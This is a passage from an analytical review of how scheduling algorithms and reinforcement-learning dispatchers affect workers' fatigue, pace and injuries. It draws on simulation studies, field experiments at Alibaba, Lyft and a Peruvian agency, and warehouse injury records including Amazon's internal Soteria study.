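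The difference between 61.81 and 20.52 reflects more than the effect of protecting people. The unconstrained policy also slightly exceeded the limit on the ratio of totes, and the constrained policy stayed well below the human limit, by 83.21. The human limit also doesn't measure strain, because it is based on the number of totes waiting, and a person who faces a long queue may hurry or may carry on as before. The paper presents the limit as a way to prevent overload and keep the operation stable, and it notes that human stations also take capacity away from other work.

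A causal influence diagram of this simulator would contain a path from the assignment through the human queue to the reward, but none through fatigue. The learner therefore has an incentive to load people with work but can have no incentive to tire them. In a real building the same policy could do both, and the simulation does not show whether workers with those queues would speed up or wear out.

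### Sharing out the heavy lifting

Two years earlier, Smit, Bukhsh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Efficient and Fair Policies for Uncertainty-Aware Collaborative Human-Robot Order Picking*, gave a learner an explicit goal concerning people. They simulated a supermarket warehouse in which robots drive from shelf to shelf and human pickers walk to meet them and load the goods. The learner decides where each free picker goes next, aiming to finish a set of orders quickly and to even out the lifting. They measured evenness as the standard deviation, across pickers, of the total weight each one lifts. In such a warehouse, a box of crisps weighs about a kilogram and a pack of drinks can weigh ten or fifteen times as much.

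Much of this simulator is based on real records. The product weights and order patterns come from a grocery distribution center, and a simulated pick takes 11.3 seconds on average, compared with 12.3 in the company's data. But the simulated pickers do not tire. The simulator draws a new walking speed for every trip from the same distribution, so a picker who has just lifted a ton of drinks walks as fast, on average, as one who has just arrived.

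In large simulated warehouses, some of the learned policies were 20% more efficient than the company's own rule and reduced the spread in lifted weight by 90%. This agrees with the earlier example, in which the router could share out the heavy items with little loss of efficiency.

A policy can distribute work more evenly and still make almost everyone lift more per hour. Suppose pickers used to take an hour to complete a set of orders, lifting 1,000 kg each on average with a standard deviation of 100 kg. If a new policy cuts the time to 48 minutes and the standard deviation to 10 kg, the work is much fairer by the study's measure, but the average picker now lifts 1,250 kg an hour. A picker who stays one standard deviation above the average goes from 1,100 kg an hour to about 1,263. Whether this harms pickers depends on what they do with the 12 minutes saved, which a warehouse will usually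 fill with more orders.

*When the manager is an algorithm* (Bláfoss, Andersen and colleagues, 2025), from Denmark's National Research Centre for the Working Environment, addresses the same problem with a fixed rule instead of a learned scheduler. It describes warehouses where software tells workers through headsets what to lift next. The group had found that this software distributes the lifting unevenly, with consequences for workers' backs. Their remedy, the "Ergorithm", scores each pallet from 0 to 1. Pallets with lighter goods that lie farther apart score below 0.5, and pallets with heavier goods that lie close together score above 0.5. The rule alternates the two kinds to keep each worker's average at 0.5.

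Alternation also spreads the load over time, which a daily total cannot show. A picker who lifts all her drinks in the first two hours counts the same under Smit and colleagues' measure as one who lifts them throughout the day. The Ergorithm gives a picker a lighter pallet after each heavy one, and Bláfoss and colleagues expect this variation to give her time to recover.

Their results so far are preliminary. Compared with current software, the rule brought workers' average scores closer to 0.5 and spread daily lifting more evenly among workers, without lowering productivity. The team also simulated days with fewer staff or more orders, and concluded that the rule is feasible in theory. They have not yet reported whether it reduces back pain.

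In group interviews, workers liked the idea but worried about meeting their performance targets. They judged pallets by how they affected those targets, while the researchers judged them by physical strain, so the two groups disagreed about which pallets were good. A light pallet whose goods lie far apart may be easy on the back but make the target harder to meet. A scheduler can therefore share out the weight while everyone still feels pressure to hurry to meet the target.

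### Pickers who slow down after a hard rack

*Robot Scheduling for Mobile-Rack Warehouses* (Wang, Sheu and colleagues, 2021) models pickers using records of real people. The data came from a large Chinese online retailer and covered six days at a warehouse for small cosmetics, where nine pickers stood at stations and about 40 robots brought them racks. The same picker sometimes took more than twice as long to pick the same items from the same rack on one day as on the next. The long times mostly came after racks where the picker had to climb a ladder for many items, and the pickers confirmed the connection.

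The team first estimated how many minutes an average skilled picker would need for each rack, given how many items lay on the bottom, middle and top shelves. They sorted the racks into five levels of workload. They then divided the time a picker actually took by the expected time. A ratio near 1 is her normal state, with two better states below it and two worse states above. In the model, a picker takes about a third longer than expected in the worst state and about a third less in the best, so the same work takes her about twice as long in the worst state as in the best.

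Finally, they counted how often each picker moved from one state to another after a rack of each workload level. A rack with a higher workload made the picker more likely to be in a worse state for the next rack.

An optimizer can use these probabilities to find an assignment and order of racks that minimizes the expected total picking time. Suppose a ladder rack has left a picker in the worst state. A rack that should take three minutes now takes her four, but a one-minute rack takes only 20 seconds longer, and the light work may bring her back to normal before the next heavy rack. The optimizer calculates the order from the estimated probabilities rather than learning it by trial and error.

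Picking took 10% less time under the resulting schedules than under schedules that ignored the pickers' condition. In this model, the racks hold the same items whatever their order and the robots always arrive on time, so the schedule can save time almost only by changing the state pickers are in when they reach each rack. Nearly the whole saving is therefore an effect through workers, the part of a gain in output that arises because the system changed the people. The optimizer has an influence incentive, and here it leads to better-rested pickers. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest that robots should respond to pickers' states, "or even" manage them.

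That benefit is limited. The model's objective leaves out the picker's state at the end of the batch, so the after-effects of a heavy rack don't count if it comes last. The model also treats breaks as fixed, because company policy sets them.

In *Human Aspects in Collaborative Order Picking*, learning agents, one for each robot, assign people short breaks as well as orders, using sensor data about their stress and recovery. The reward includes stress and recovery alongside performance. The learned policy reduced the time people spent under stress by up to 50% compared with the benchmark policies, with similar efficiency. Results may differ in other settings, according to the paper.

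This study rewards its scheduler for lowering workers' stress, so it addresses a different question from that of Wang and colleagues. It suggests that a scheduler rewarded this way can protect workers with little loss of performance. It gives no reason to expect breaks from a scheduler rewarded only for output. The Chinese model does give a reason to expect them, but only when fatigue slows a picker within the same batch of racks.

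### Contractors at the edge of burnout

The clearest case of a learner that wears people out comes from a simulated crowdsourcing platform, where software assigns each incoming task to one of 100 contractors. Banerjee (2026), in *Sustainable Multi-Agent Crowdsourcing via Physics-Informed Bandits*, gives every contractor a fatigue level between 0 and 1, which changes after each task on the platform:

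- if she got the task: new fatigue = fatigue + load
- if she did not: new fatigue = fatigue − recovery

Fatigue has no effect on a contractor's work until it passes a burnout threshold. Above the threshold, her chance of completing a task successfully drops to a tenth of its usual value. When fatigue exceeds three-quarters of the threshold, she signals that she wants a reduced load, and each task then adds only half as much fatigue.

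The learners in this study are bandits, which repeatedly choose among options, observe the outcomes and increasingly choose the options that have produced better results. They score each option by its immediate result, plus a bonus for options they have little data on, and do not plan ahead. Banerjee's own design starts with knowledge from simulated practice data and has access to each contractor's fatigue and signal. The table shows averages over five runs of 200 tasks.

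| Method | Success rate late in the run | Tasks given to burned-out contractors | Contractors used | Tasks given to contractors who had signaled fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee's learner | 55.5% | 25.8 | 7.6 | 37.4% |
| Fixed ranking on several criteria | 53.8% | 28.8 | 5.8 | 38.4% |
| LinUCB, a standard bandit | 51.8% | 0.2 | 99.6 | 0.4% |
| Cheapest contractor | 46.3% | 6.2 | 13.8 | 8.9% |
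| Thompson sampling, another bandit | 44.9% | 0 | 96.6 | 0% |

Banerjee's learner had the highest success rate. It used fewer than eight contractors, and about one task in eight went to someone already burned out. The last column shows that it sent tasks to people who had signaled fatigue almost as often as a ranking that ignored fatigue altogether. This doesn't support the paper's description of the learner as having used the fatigue signal to avoid those people. It may have had too little time to learn to do so, since its practice data contained no fatigue and it then saw only 200 tasks.

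LinUCB avoided burnout almost completely, and its late success rate was less than four percentage points lower, a difference comparable to the variation between runs. It did worse early on, with 44.2% success in the first hundred tasks compared with 57.7%. Banerjee considers LinUCB's approach impractical because a platform would have to keep re-engaging all 100 contractors. That objection carries some weight for freelancers but little for a warehouse, where everyone on the shift is already present and paid.

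The fatigue rule rewards keeping people tired. Suppose a contractor has a burnout threshold of 0.8, a load of 0.2 per task and a recovery of 0.05 per idle step (made-up values). If she is rested, at a fatigue of 0.1, a task takes her to 0.3 and she needs four idle steps to get back to 0.1, so the platform can use her in one step out of five. If she is at 0.65, she has signaled fatigue and a task adds only 0.1, so she needs only two idle steps and the platform can use her in one step out of three. Her work is just as good in both cases, so a scheduler with a long horizon would score higher by holding its best contractors just below burnout.

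Banerjee's learner doesn't plan far enough ahead to pursue this deliberately, but the incentive still exists. It comes from the assumption that someone who asks for less work does the same task equally well with half the burden, which seems wrong for people.

As in the two-state example of the fresh and tired worker, replacing workers improved the learner's results. Banerjee measured regret, the success that an allocation loses compared with always choosing the most capable contractor in an unfatigued state. The learner's regret was 56.4 with a stable workforce and 48.2 when half of the contractors were replaced at random. Banerjee attributes the drop to the arrival of rested people. The reward doesn't include the cost of recruiting or training them. When fatigue built up twice as fast, the learner gave 84.4 of its 200 tasks to burned-out contractors, compared with 97.4 under the fixed ranking.

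A scheduler can also respond to fatigue by giving some people no work. *How to Maximize Efficiency in Systems with Exhausted Workers* (Sariisik, Bastopcu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes workers who become exhausted after every task and recover at random. The software can check only a limited number of workers per hour, and its goal is to complete as many tasks as possible. In the version where it assigns work only to fully efficient workers, the best rule may give no tasks to those who lose efficiency quickly relative to how fast they regain it. The model covers distributed systems in general, and its "workers" may be computers. If the workers were people paid by the task, the same rule would take income from those who recover slowly, such as some older or disabled workers, without tiring anyone.

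### Fatigue that only accumulates

*Learning to defer* is the name for a different allocation problem, in which an AI system decides whether to classify a case itself or refer it to a human expert. Most work on it assumes that the expert is equally accurate all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, put the number of cases the expert has already handled into the state. Her accuracy first rises as she warms up, and then falls along an S-shaped curve:

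accuracy = base + (peak − base) / (1 + e^(k(n − m)))

Here n is the number of cases she has handled, m is the point at which her accuracy is halfway between its peak and its lowest level, and k sets how steeply it declines. In one example, with a session of 100 images, her accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% after five referred cases, falls to 85% after about 38 and levels off at 70%. She does not recover during the session and starts the next one fresh.

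Training rewards a correct answer, whether it comes from the AI or the expert, and keeps the share of cases referred to the expert within a set range. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested the system on four image collections, with simulated experts. They scored each method by its accuracy averaged over every possible division of labor between the AI and the expert.

Taking fatigue into account helped more when fatigue was severe. On a collection of everyday images, the fatigue-aware method scored 79.6 when the expert stayed above 80% accuracy, and the best rival scored 78.8. When the expert tired rapidly, the scores were 72.4 and 67.4. These figures are for systems tested on the same fatigue pattern they were trained on, but the advantage was similar when the test pattern was new.

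In this model, the learner cannot rest the expert. Her chance of being right depends on how many cases she has handled, not on which image she sees or how long she has waited since the last one. The number of referrals therefore determines her expected number of mistakes. The learner can gain by referring fewer cases, or by referring those that the AI would get wrong, but not by spacing them out. A policy trained in this model would get no reward for scheduling a pause before a difficult case, even if pauses help real radiologists a great deal.

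Skill raises the opposite problem, because it grows with work and fades without it. *Learning to Schedule Machines and Operators* (Taji, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) simulates a factory with 20 machines and 12 operators, who get faster at a task with each unit they make and slower again if they go long enough without doing it. A deep Q-learning system, which uses a neural network to estimate the long-run value of each choice, selects the next product to work on. A fixed formula then selects the machine and the operator.

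Over ten simulated weeks, the learner's average reward was 17% higher than that of a rule that always picks the most urgent order, and 14% higher than that of a rule that picks the shortest job. Part of the reward is the time operators save against the standard time, so the reward rises as they become more skilled. The learner receives data on operators' availability but not their skill. It may still have an incentive to change their skill, because its choice of product determines which tasks they practice. It is unclear whether this learner did so, since its higher reward could also come from ordering the jobs better.

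### Which equations describe real people

| Study | What work does to the simulated person | Recovery | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sengupta and colleagues | No fatigue or skill | None needed | No human data on fatigue |
| Smit and colleagues | No lasting effect; pick times vary at random | None needed | A grocery warehouse's products and pick times |
| Wang and colleagues | May slow her on the next rack | Possible after any rack, likelier after a light one | Six days of records for nine pickers |
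| Banerjee | Adds a fixed amount of fatigue; success collapses past a threshold | A fixed amount per idle step | Assumed |
| Sariisik and colleagues | Exhausts her after every task | Random, and slow after a task | Assumed |
| Zhang and colleagues | Raises, then lowers, her accuracy | None until the next session | Assumed ranges, with one comparison to radiologists |
| Taji and colleagues | Makes her faster at the task she repeats | Not modeled; skill fades after a gap | Assumed |

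These equations largely determine which policies can succeed, so three learners with the same reward but different equations would treat the same tired worker in three different ways. Under Banerjee's rule, fatigue is harmless up to the threshold, so a scheduler loses nothing by keeping people close to it. In the deferral model, nobody recovers during a session, so rest has no benefit. In the Chinese warehouse, a picker may recover within minutes while handling a light rack, so mixing heavy and light racks helps.

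Some of the assumptions are mainly for convenience. In the model of Sariisik and colleagues, a single rate sets both how fast an idle worker loses efficiency and how fast an exhausted one recovers. A worker who loses efficiency quickly when idle therefore also recovers quickly after a task, and the paper gives no evidence that people work this way. Taji and colleagues take the general shape of learning and forgetting from research on real workers, but they call their numbers artificial and say that better ones still have to come from factory records.

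Zhang and colleagues compared their assumed curve with figures that Cowley and Gale published in 1997 for radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. A system trained only on the assumed curves still outperformed its rivals when the simulated expert tired in this way. The comparison supports the downward part of the curve but gives less support to the upward part, because the radiologists showed no warming-up phase. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats every case as equally tiring and may miss differences between individuals.

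Of the models in the table, only that of Wang and colleagues has fatigue dynamics estimated from people at work, and those estimates rest on little data. With five states and five workload levels, the model needs five probabilities for each of 25 combinations, all estimated from six days of records for each picker. It also infers a picker's state entirely from her speed, so it can't distinguish exhaustion from stopping to help a colleague, or detect pain that doesn't slow her. Six days of records also could not show fatigue that builds up over weeks.

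To calculate the 10% saving, Wang and colleagues also assumed that the probabilities they had estimated under the old schedule would stay the same under a new one, but those probabilities might change. A picker who notices that an easy rack now follows every ladder rack may stop pacing herself on the ladder, or may use the easy rack to rest. If managers see the faster times and raise the target, she has reason to hold back, as in Weitzman's ratchet model.

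Few of the simulated workers respond in these ways. Banerjee's contractors can ask for a lighter load, but they do so by a fixed rule, and they leave at random rather than from exhaustion. The studies therefore show which policies a reward favors if people behave as the equations prescribe. Sengupta and colleagues' finding requires the fewest assumptions about people, because a reward that counts only emptied totes will favor any station that empties more of them. Predictions about rest and recovery require many more assumptions, and only observing people who work under the new schedule can confirm them.

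## Experiments with real workers: responses to algorithmic direction

Output under a new schedule also depends on the season, the orders and who is on shift, so measuring the schedule's effect requires a good comparison. In a randomized experiment, researchers randomly choose which workers, orders or hours get the new arrangement. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference afterwards is probably due to the arrangement. Researchers have run such experiments in warehouses, on ride-hailing and delivery platforms and in a government office. However, some of the most useful evidence on fatigue comes from non-randomized data from a hospital.

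### Faster under load, slower afterwards

In *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, Kc and Terwiesch (2009) used daily changes in demand at a large American teaching hospital as a natural experiment, meaning that nobody arranged the variation for research. The hospital's transporters move patients between departments. Their work resembles order picking in several ways: it is physically demanding, a dispatcher gives each request to a free worker, and a tracking system times the trips.

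They measured load as the share of transporters who were busy in the hour when a trip began, and overwork as the amount by which a transporter's load in the preceding hours exceeded the shift average. They then compared 17,000 trips, adjusting for route, equipment, time of day and individual transporter.

When load was 20% higher, trips were about 3% faster, saving 20 to 30 seconds on the average 13-minute trip. Overwork lengthened trips, by about 0.9% for transporters whose load had been 0.1 above the shift's average for four hours.

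These two estimates suggest roughly how a busy spell affects trip times. If the load rises 20% from its average of 0.76, to 0.91, trips are at first 3.1% faster. After four hours at that level, overwork has added 1.4% to trip times, so trips are only 1.7% faster. Once the load returns to normal, trips are slower than usual for a while. This slowdown is smaller than the earlier gain, so an optimizer scored on trip times would still score better by keeping the load high, even if its horizon included the slowdown.

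The evidence is weaker for the slowdown than for the speed-up. Kc and Terwiesch tried several lengths for the period of overwork and kept the one that fit best, four hours, so the reported p-value of 0.05 probably overstates the strength of the evidence. They also inferred fatigue from the number of requests instead of measuring it directly. However, transporters and their managers said in interviews that people visibly slow down at the end of busy shifts. The hospital kept no record of errors such as taking a patient to the wrong place, so the study can't show whether faster trips were also worse.

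The second half of the study covers 2,740 heart and chest surgery patients between 2003 and 2006. Their stays averaged 12.9 days and were about 20% shorter when the unit's load was 10% higher. But each 1% of load above the usual level during the preceding week lengthened stays by about six hours, or 2%. At that rate, a week at 10% above the usual load would cancel most or all of the gain in speed.

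Length of stay is a poor measure of how fast staff work, because a full unit can also free a bed by sending a patient home early. Kc and Terwiesch found signs of this, and of a small associated increase in deaths after discharge. A 10% increase in overwork was also associated with a 2% increase in the likelihood of death. A score based only on length of stay would have counted early discharges as improvements.

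A later hospital study, *Past the Point of Speeding Up*, found an N-shaped relationship between occupancy and length of stay. As a hospital fills, stays first get longer, then shorter, and then longer again once employees can no longer compensate by working harder. A scheduler that learned only from data in the middle range would wrongly predict that adding more load would keep making people faster. The study estimated that bringing in flexible staff at busy times could save its hospitals up to $138 million over 23 months.

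### The same work from a different source

In an experiment at an Alibaba warehouse, Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) randomly divided pickers into two groups for 15 days (*The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*). One group got its lists of items from a machine that appeared to use an algorithm to distribute them. The other group got them from a person who appeared to choose how to distribute them. The same rule actually assigned the lists in both groups, so only the apparent source of the work differed.

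UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* adds that the 2019 experiment involved 50 workers and nearly 4,500 lists of about 20 items each. Pickers in the machine group scanned a bar code to get their next list. After that, the procedure was the same for everyone.

The machine group rated the assignment process about one standard deviation fairer and picked 15.6 to 17.9% more efficiently. The lower figure adjusts for differences in the workers, the time of day and the workload. Alibaba paid these pickers by the hour, so the machine group picked faster for the same hourly pay. The difference was largest among workers who cared most about fairness, and it lasted beyond the first day. A second experiment with other warehouse workers gave similar results.

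Since the lists were equivalent, almost all of this gain came from how workers responded. It is less clear which group changed, because neither kept the earlier practice of taking printed lists from a pile on a table. The machine may have made pickers faster, or the human distributor may have made them slower, perhaps because they suspected favoritism. A third group that kept using the pile would have helped settle this. With only about 25 people in each group, a few unusually quick pickers could also explain the result, although the second experiment makes this less likely.

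Besides measuring output, Bai and colleagues asked workers after their shifts how fair they found the process, but not how tired they were. The 15-day experiment was also too short to show whether a faster pace leads to injuries or resignations. The finding matters more for the firm than for software that decides only who picks what, because an optimizer would need some control over how instructions reach people to exploit it, for instance whether they appear to come from a supervisor.

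*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) notes that some earlier experiments found higher productivity under AI management, particularly when workers expected a human manager to be biased, while others found negative reactions. It attributes part of the disagreement to the difficulty of imitating AI management in a laboratory. Its own experiment found that people under an AI manager accept lower pay without losing motivation. This would give a firm that counts wages in its score another way to gain from workers' reactions.

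### How much to leave to people's judgment

The Alibaba packing experiment mentioned earlier, reported in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), examined whether packers comply with software that tells them which box to use and how to fill it. The packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. According to the paper, they do so either because they have a better solution, as with the items they knew would fold, or because the instruction is too complicated and they are unable or unwilling to follow it exactly.

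The team trained a model to predict which packages workers would switch to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the old or the new software. Among the targeted packages, switching fell from 29.5% to 23.8% and packing time fell by 4.5%.

The time saving is surprisingly large, given that the new software prevented only 5.7 switches per hundred targeted packages. Each prevented switch would have to save about four-fifths of the average packing time to account for all of it. Some of the saving therefore probably came from packages for which packers would have followed either instruction but found the new one easier to carry out.

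Because the experiment randomized orders rather than people, a packer could get both kinds of instruction in the same shift. This design is good for comparing instructions, but it can't show whether packers become more obedient over time. The result could have occurred without any change in the packers, because the software's instructions came closer to what they would do anyway, as the theory of adherence-aware advice recommends.

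Another way to accommodate workers' judgment is to let them choose from an algorithm's recommendations. Kyung, in *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker?*, ran a randomized experiment with members of one of Asia's largest unions of delivery riders. One group had to take the orders an algorithm assigned, a second chose from a list the algorithm recommended, and a third worked without algorithmic direction. Riders who chose from the list took longer to deliver than those with assigned orders, but made more profit. They also reported more autonomy and a greater sense of proficiency than either of the other groups.

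These outcomes reflect the riders' own interests more closely than picking speed or packing time does. An optimizer rewarded for faster delivery would assign the orders, while one rewarded for riders' profit would let riders choose them. However, Kyung measured profit relative to the distance travelled, and a rider who takes longer over each order could earn more per kilometer without earning more per hour.

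Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, studied software that took over case assignment from managers at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where legal analysts prepare cases against companies. The agency built an algorithm that fitted cases into each analyst's available time, based on their complexity, legal deadlines and the expected duration of each stage. It used a fixed calculation and did not learn from results. Of the 95 analysts in the experiment, 56 received the algorithm's lists and 39 received cases from their managers. Separately, the researchers randomized whether a case displayed a suggested completion date.

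By the end of 2023, four to five months after the cases were assigned, analysts with manager-assigned cases had finished 40.4% of them. Assignment by algorithm lowered completion by about five percentage points, and a suggested date raised it by about four. Neither estimate is firm, because both narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Without adjustment for case and analyst characteristics, the algorithm's effect could easily be zero.

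Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute the result to skill. Managers tended to give complex cases to experienced analysts, but the algorithm did not. It had no data on how well people wrote or how reliable they were under pressure. It also produced its lists before the agency had hired 34 of the analysts, so it could not have accounted for their individual abilities. The managers had fewer people to assign than usual and may have taken more care over each one, which would make the algorithm look worse than it would in ordinary use.

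The algorithm in Peru distributed work more evenly, but this also changed who did what, whereas Alibaba's two groups of pickers got equivalent work. That difference may explain why the more even workloads in Peru didn't help, even though Alibaba's pickers responded strongly to a process that seemed fair. A scheduler can gain from seeming impartial and still lose output by ignoring differences in skill.

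The suggested dates were a mild form of pace target, since analysts were free to ignore them. They had most of their effect on cases that managers had assigned. Many analysts had both dated and undated cases on their lists, so some of the gain could come from doing the dated cases first rather than from completing more cases overall. The extra completions brought no visible drop in quality, as fines, appeals and appeal outcomes were much the same across the groups. However, all the data came from administrative records, which cannot show whether analysts met the dates by organizing their work better or by staying late.

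### Letting workers redesign the system

In all these experiments, the researchers or the firm decided what the software would do. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025), a study for the OECD, tested what happens when the people affected have a say. In three German manufacturing firms, workers took part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system, and the researchers altered it in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and members of the works council, the elected body that represents employees, then discussed how the system should work.

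The participants agreed on a design that improved job quality and that they believed would preserve the firm's productivity gains. The outcome is called a "win-win" on the basis of that belief, not a count of output from a production line that had used the new design for some months. The participants know the work well, but they had just negotiated the compromise they were assessing, which may have led them to judge it favorably.

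The experiment is stronger evidence that agreement is possible than that it has no drawbacks. Managers who have to meet output targets had a reason to object to any design that would clearly lower production, so their consent is some evidence that this one would not. German firms have experience of negotiating with works councils, whose legal rights are discussed later, and agreement may be harder to reach where there is no works council. Milanez recommends repeating the experiment with more participants and in other sectors and countries.

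### Learning schedulers in live use

None of the systems described so far learned from its own assignments which kinds earn more. The best-documented trials of schedulers that do are in ride-hailing. In 2021, Lyft tested a reinforcement-learning system for matching drivers with passengers. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the first documented ride-hailing matcher to learn in real time.

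Every few seconds, the system chooses which waiting requests to match with which available drivers. Sending the nearest driver is often a poor choice, because each trip also determines where that driver will be available next. The system therefore estimates how much an available driver at a given place and time will earn over the following hours. If two drivers start in Oakland at 7 a.m. and one goes on to earn $300 and the other $150, the estimate for that place and time is their average, $225.

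A trip's value is then its fare plus the estimate for the destination, minus the estimate for the starting point:

value of trip = fare + estimate at destination − estimate at start

In a made-up example, a driver is downtown, where the estimate is $170. A $12 trip to a quiet suburb with an estimate of $150 is worth 12 + 150 − 170, or −$8. A $9 trip to the airport, where the estimate is $175, is worth 9 + 175 − 170, or $14. The system ranks the airport trip higher despite its lower fare. The full formula also discounts later earnings and allows for cancellations. After each trip, the system compares the outcome with its prediction and adjusts its estimates.

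Lyft tested the new matching system by switching each entire region back and forth between it and the old one for about a month. Giving the new system to only half of the drivers would have changed conditions for the other half as well, because the system moves drivers to where passengers need them. Lyft randomized which version came first in each pair of time slots, reversed the order the following week, and discarded data from around each switch.

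| Outcome in Lyft's trial | Change under the learning system |
|---|---|
| Requests for which Lyft found no driver | −13% |
| Requests that riders cancelled | −3% |
| Completed rides with a five-star rating | +1% |
| Lyft's revenue | Over $30 million more a year |

Azagirre and colleagues write that drivers also benefited, through higher earnings opportunities. This is plausible because the learning system uses drivers' fares as its reward, but none of the four published outcomes measures drivers' pay, hours or fatigue. The system let drivers serve millions more riders a year. Unless they worked longer, they must have spent less time waiting between rides, which is unpaid but gives them a chance to rest.

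*Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) reports that a system at DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, raised total driver income by more than 1.3% in tests in several cities. This is better evidence of a benefit to drivers than Lyft published, though total income can also rise because people drive for longer.

The state in Lyft's system contains the driver's location, the time, and supply and demand nearby, but not how long the driver has been working. The system therefore cannot distinguish a driver in her tenth hour from one who has just started if they are on the same street corner in the same kind of car. It does not appear able to target particular drivers for exhausting work, and it cannot give tired drivers a lighter load. Most of its gain probably came from having cars in better places, which required little change in the drivers themselves.

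The trial could not have settled this even if Lyft had recorded fatigue. Every driver in a region switched between the two systems, so a driver who was exhausted after a week had worked under both. Shorter-term fatigue would also be hard to attribute to either system. Lyft found that the market took two to three hours to stabilize after a switch, so it needed time slots of more than four hours. If drivers, like the hospital's transporters, feel the effects of the previous four hours' work, tiredness from one slot would carry over well into the next.

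The evidence on learning schedulers is more limited in warehouses. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers* reports tests only in simulators, where pickers can't walk ahead to wait for an approaching vehicle, as real pickers might.

None of these studies both randomized a learning scheduler and tracked workers' fatigue, although a company may have done so without publishing the results. The trials at Lyft and DiDi tested learning schedulers but did not report fatigue, while Kc and Terwiesch estimated the after-effects of overwork in a hospital with a human dispatcher. A trial that did both would have to keep the same people under the same scheduler for weeks, probably by randomizing whole sites, and record their fatigue as well as their output.

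## Workplace records: injuries, lifting loads and company studies

Even in Amazon's warehouses, only about six in a hundred workers have a recorded injury in a year, so a two-week experiment with fifty pickers will probably include no injuries. Employers' records cover far more people for far longer. American employers must record every work injury that needs more than first aid or that leads to days off, lighter duties or a change of job. Warehouses with 20 or more employees also report yearly totals to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that enforces workplace safety law. But nobody assigned the pace of work at random in these workplaces, so a difference in injuries between fast and slow ones may also reflect other differences between them.

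### Robots and two kinds of injury

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compared injuries at Amazon's robotic and traditional warehouses, using yearly records from 141 sites between 2016 and 2020. Robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries, meaning those that made someone miss days of work, but 77% more non-severe injuries.

George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) gives broken bones and bad falls as examples of severe injuries, and sprains and repetitive-motion problems as examples of non-severe ones. This division fits how robots change the work, since they take over long walks and heavy lifting and leave people with fewer kinds of movement at a higher pace. The team also analyzed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites called the work less exhausting, but some said they were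 expected to pick items two or three times as fast as at traditional sites. Carrier Management (2020), summarizing an investigation by the news organization Reveal, reports a wider gap, with about 100 items an hour at traditional warehouses and up to 400 at robotic ones.

Robotic warehouses may differ from traditional ones in other ways, such as their age, size or local labor market, so Burtch and colleagues also examined the busiest weeks of the year, around Black Friday and Amazon's Prime Day sale, with a method called difference-in-differences-in-differences. In a made-up example, weekly strains at traditional sites rise from 10 to 14 in a busy period, while other injuries, such as cuts and fractures, rise from 10 to 12. Strains therefore rise by two more than other injuries. At robotic sites, strains rise from 10 to 20 and other injuries from 10 to 13, a difference of seven. The estimate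 is seven minus two, or five extra strains a week at robotic sites.

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that raises all injuries in busy weeks, such as longer hours, and anything that raises strains equally at both kinds of site. Burtch and colleagues found that strains and sprains rose more at robotic sites in busy periods, and they attribute at least part of the increase in non-severe injuries to the faster pace. The method can't rule out other causes that affect strains mainly at robotic sites in those same weeks, such as a larger intake of inexperienced seasonal staff.

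Other comparisons of the same company's sites seem to disagree, partly because they define a serious injury differently. Reveal counted any injury that led to days off or job restrictions as serious, which includes many that Burtch and colleagues call non-severe. Engadget reported that, by Reveal's count, the rate of serious injuries between 2016 and 2019 was 50% higher at robotic warehouses. Amazon reports lower rates at robotic sites for 2022, both for all recordable injuries and for lost-time injuries. The difference in years may explain some of this disagreement, since Amazon may have changed its robotic sites after 2020. Amazon's comparison also doesn't adjust for differences between the buildings.

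An injury described as "non-severe" can still keep a worker off normal tasks for weeks. Injury figures in *Failure to Deliver* (2025), a report from the union-backed Strategic Organizing Center, imply that the average light-duty case at Amazon in 2024 did so for about 58 days.

The same group counted 1,032 serious injuries at Amazon's American sites in the week of Prime Day 2024, up from 770 the week before, and 1,043 in the week of Cyber Monday. Counts rise when more people work longer hours, but the rate per employee also peaked in the Prime Day and Cyber Monday weeks of 2019, according to internal data in a Reveal article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Understaffing could explain part of that. For Prime Day 2021, Amazon filled only 71% of the positions it needed, which left fewer people to handle the orders regardless of the software.

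### Project Soteria

Amazon has far better data on this question than any outsider. The Senate HELP Committee learned of two internal studies, Soteria and Elderwand, from an Amazon employee's testimony in a Washington State case. Amazon then gave the committee eight documents on those two studies and a third, but none of the emails or underlying data.

Soteria began in 2020 because injuries in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic were unexpectedly about 40% below their 2019 level. To find out why, the team analyzed more than four million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. It tested 42 variables, including order volume, items handled per hour, weight lifted, staffing, disciplinary warnings and earlier injuries.

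Injuries rose with order volume, items handled per hour and the total weight a person lifted. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slowness and more than doubled after a second or final one. In March 2020, Amazon stopped monitoring rates, paused automatic warnings for slow work and allowed unlimited unpaid leave. The team linked the pause in warnings to fewer injuries and estimated that each extra 15 hours of flexible time off lowered the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%.

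These estimates could be wrong for several reasons. Amazon changed the policies within weeks of each other, while the pandemic was changing the work in many other ways. A worker may be slow because she is already hurt, in which case the warning follows the injury instead of causing it. Someone with plenty of leave may also rest a sore back at home and never report it, which lowers reported injuries more than actual ones.

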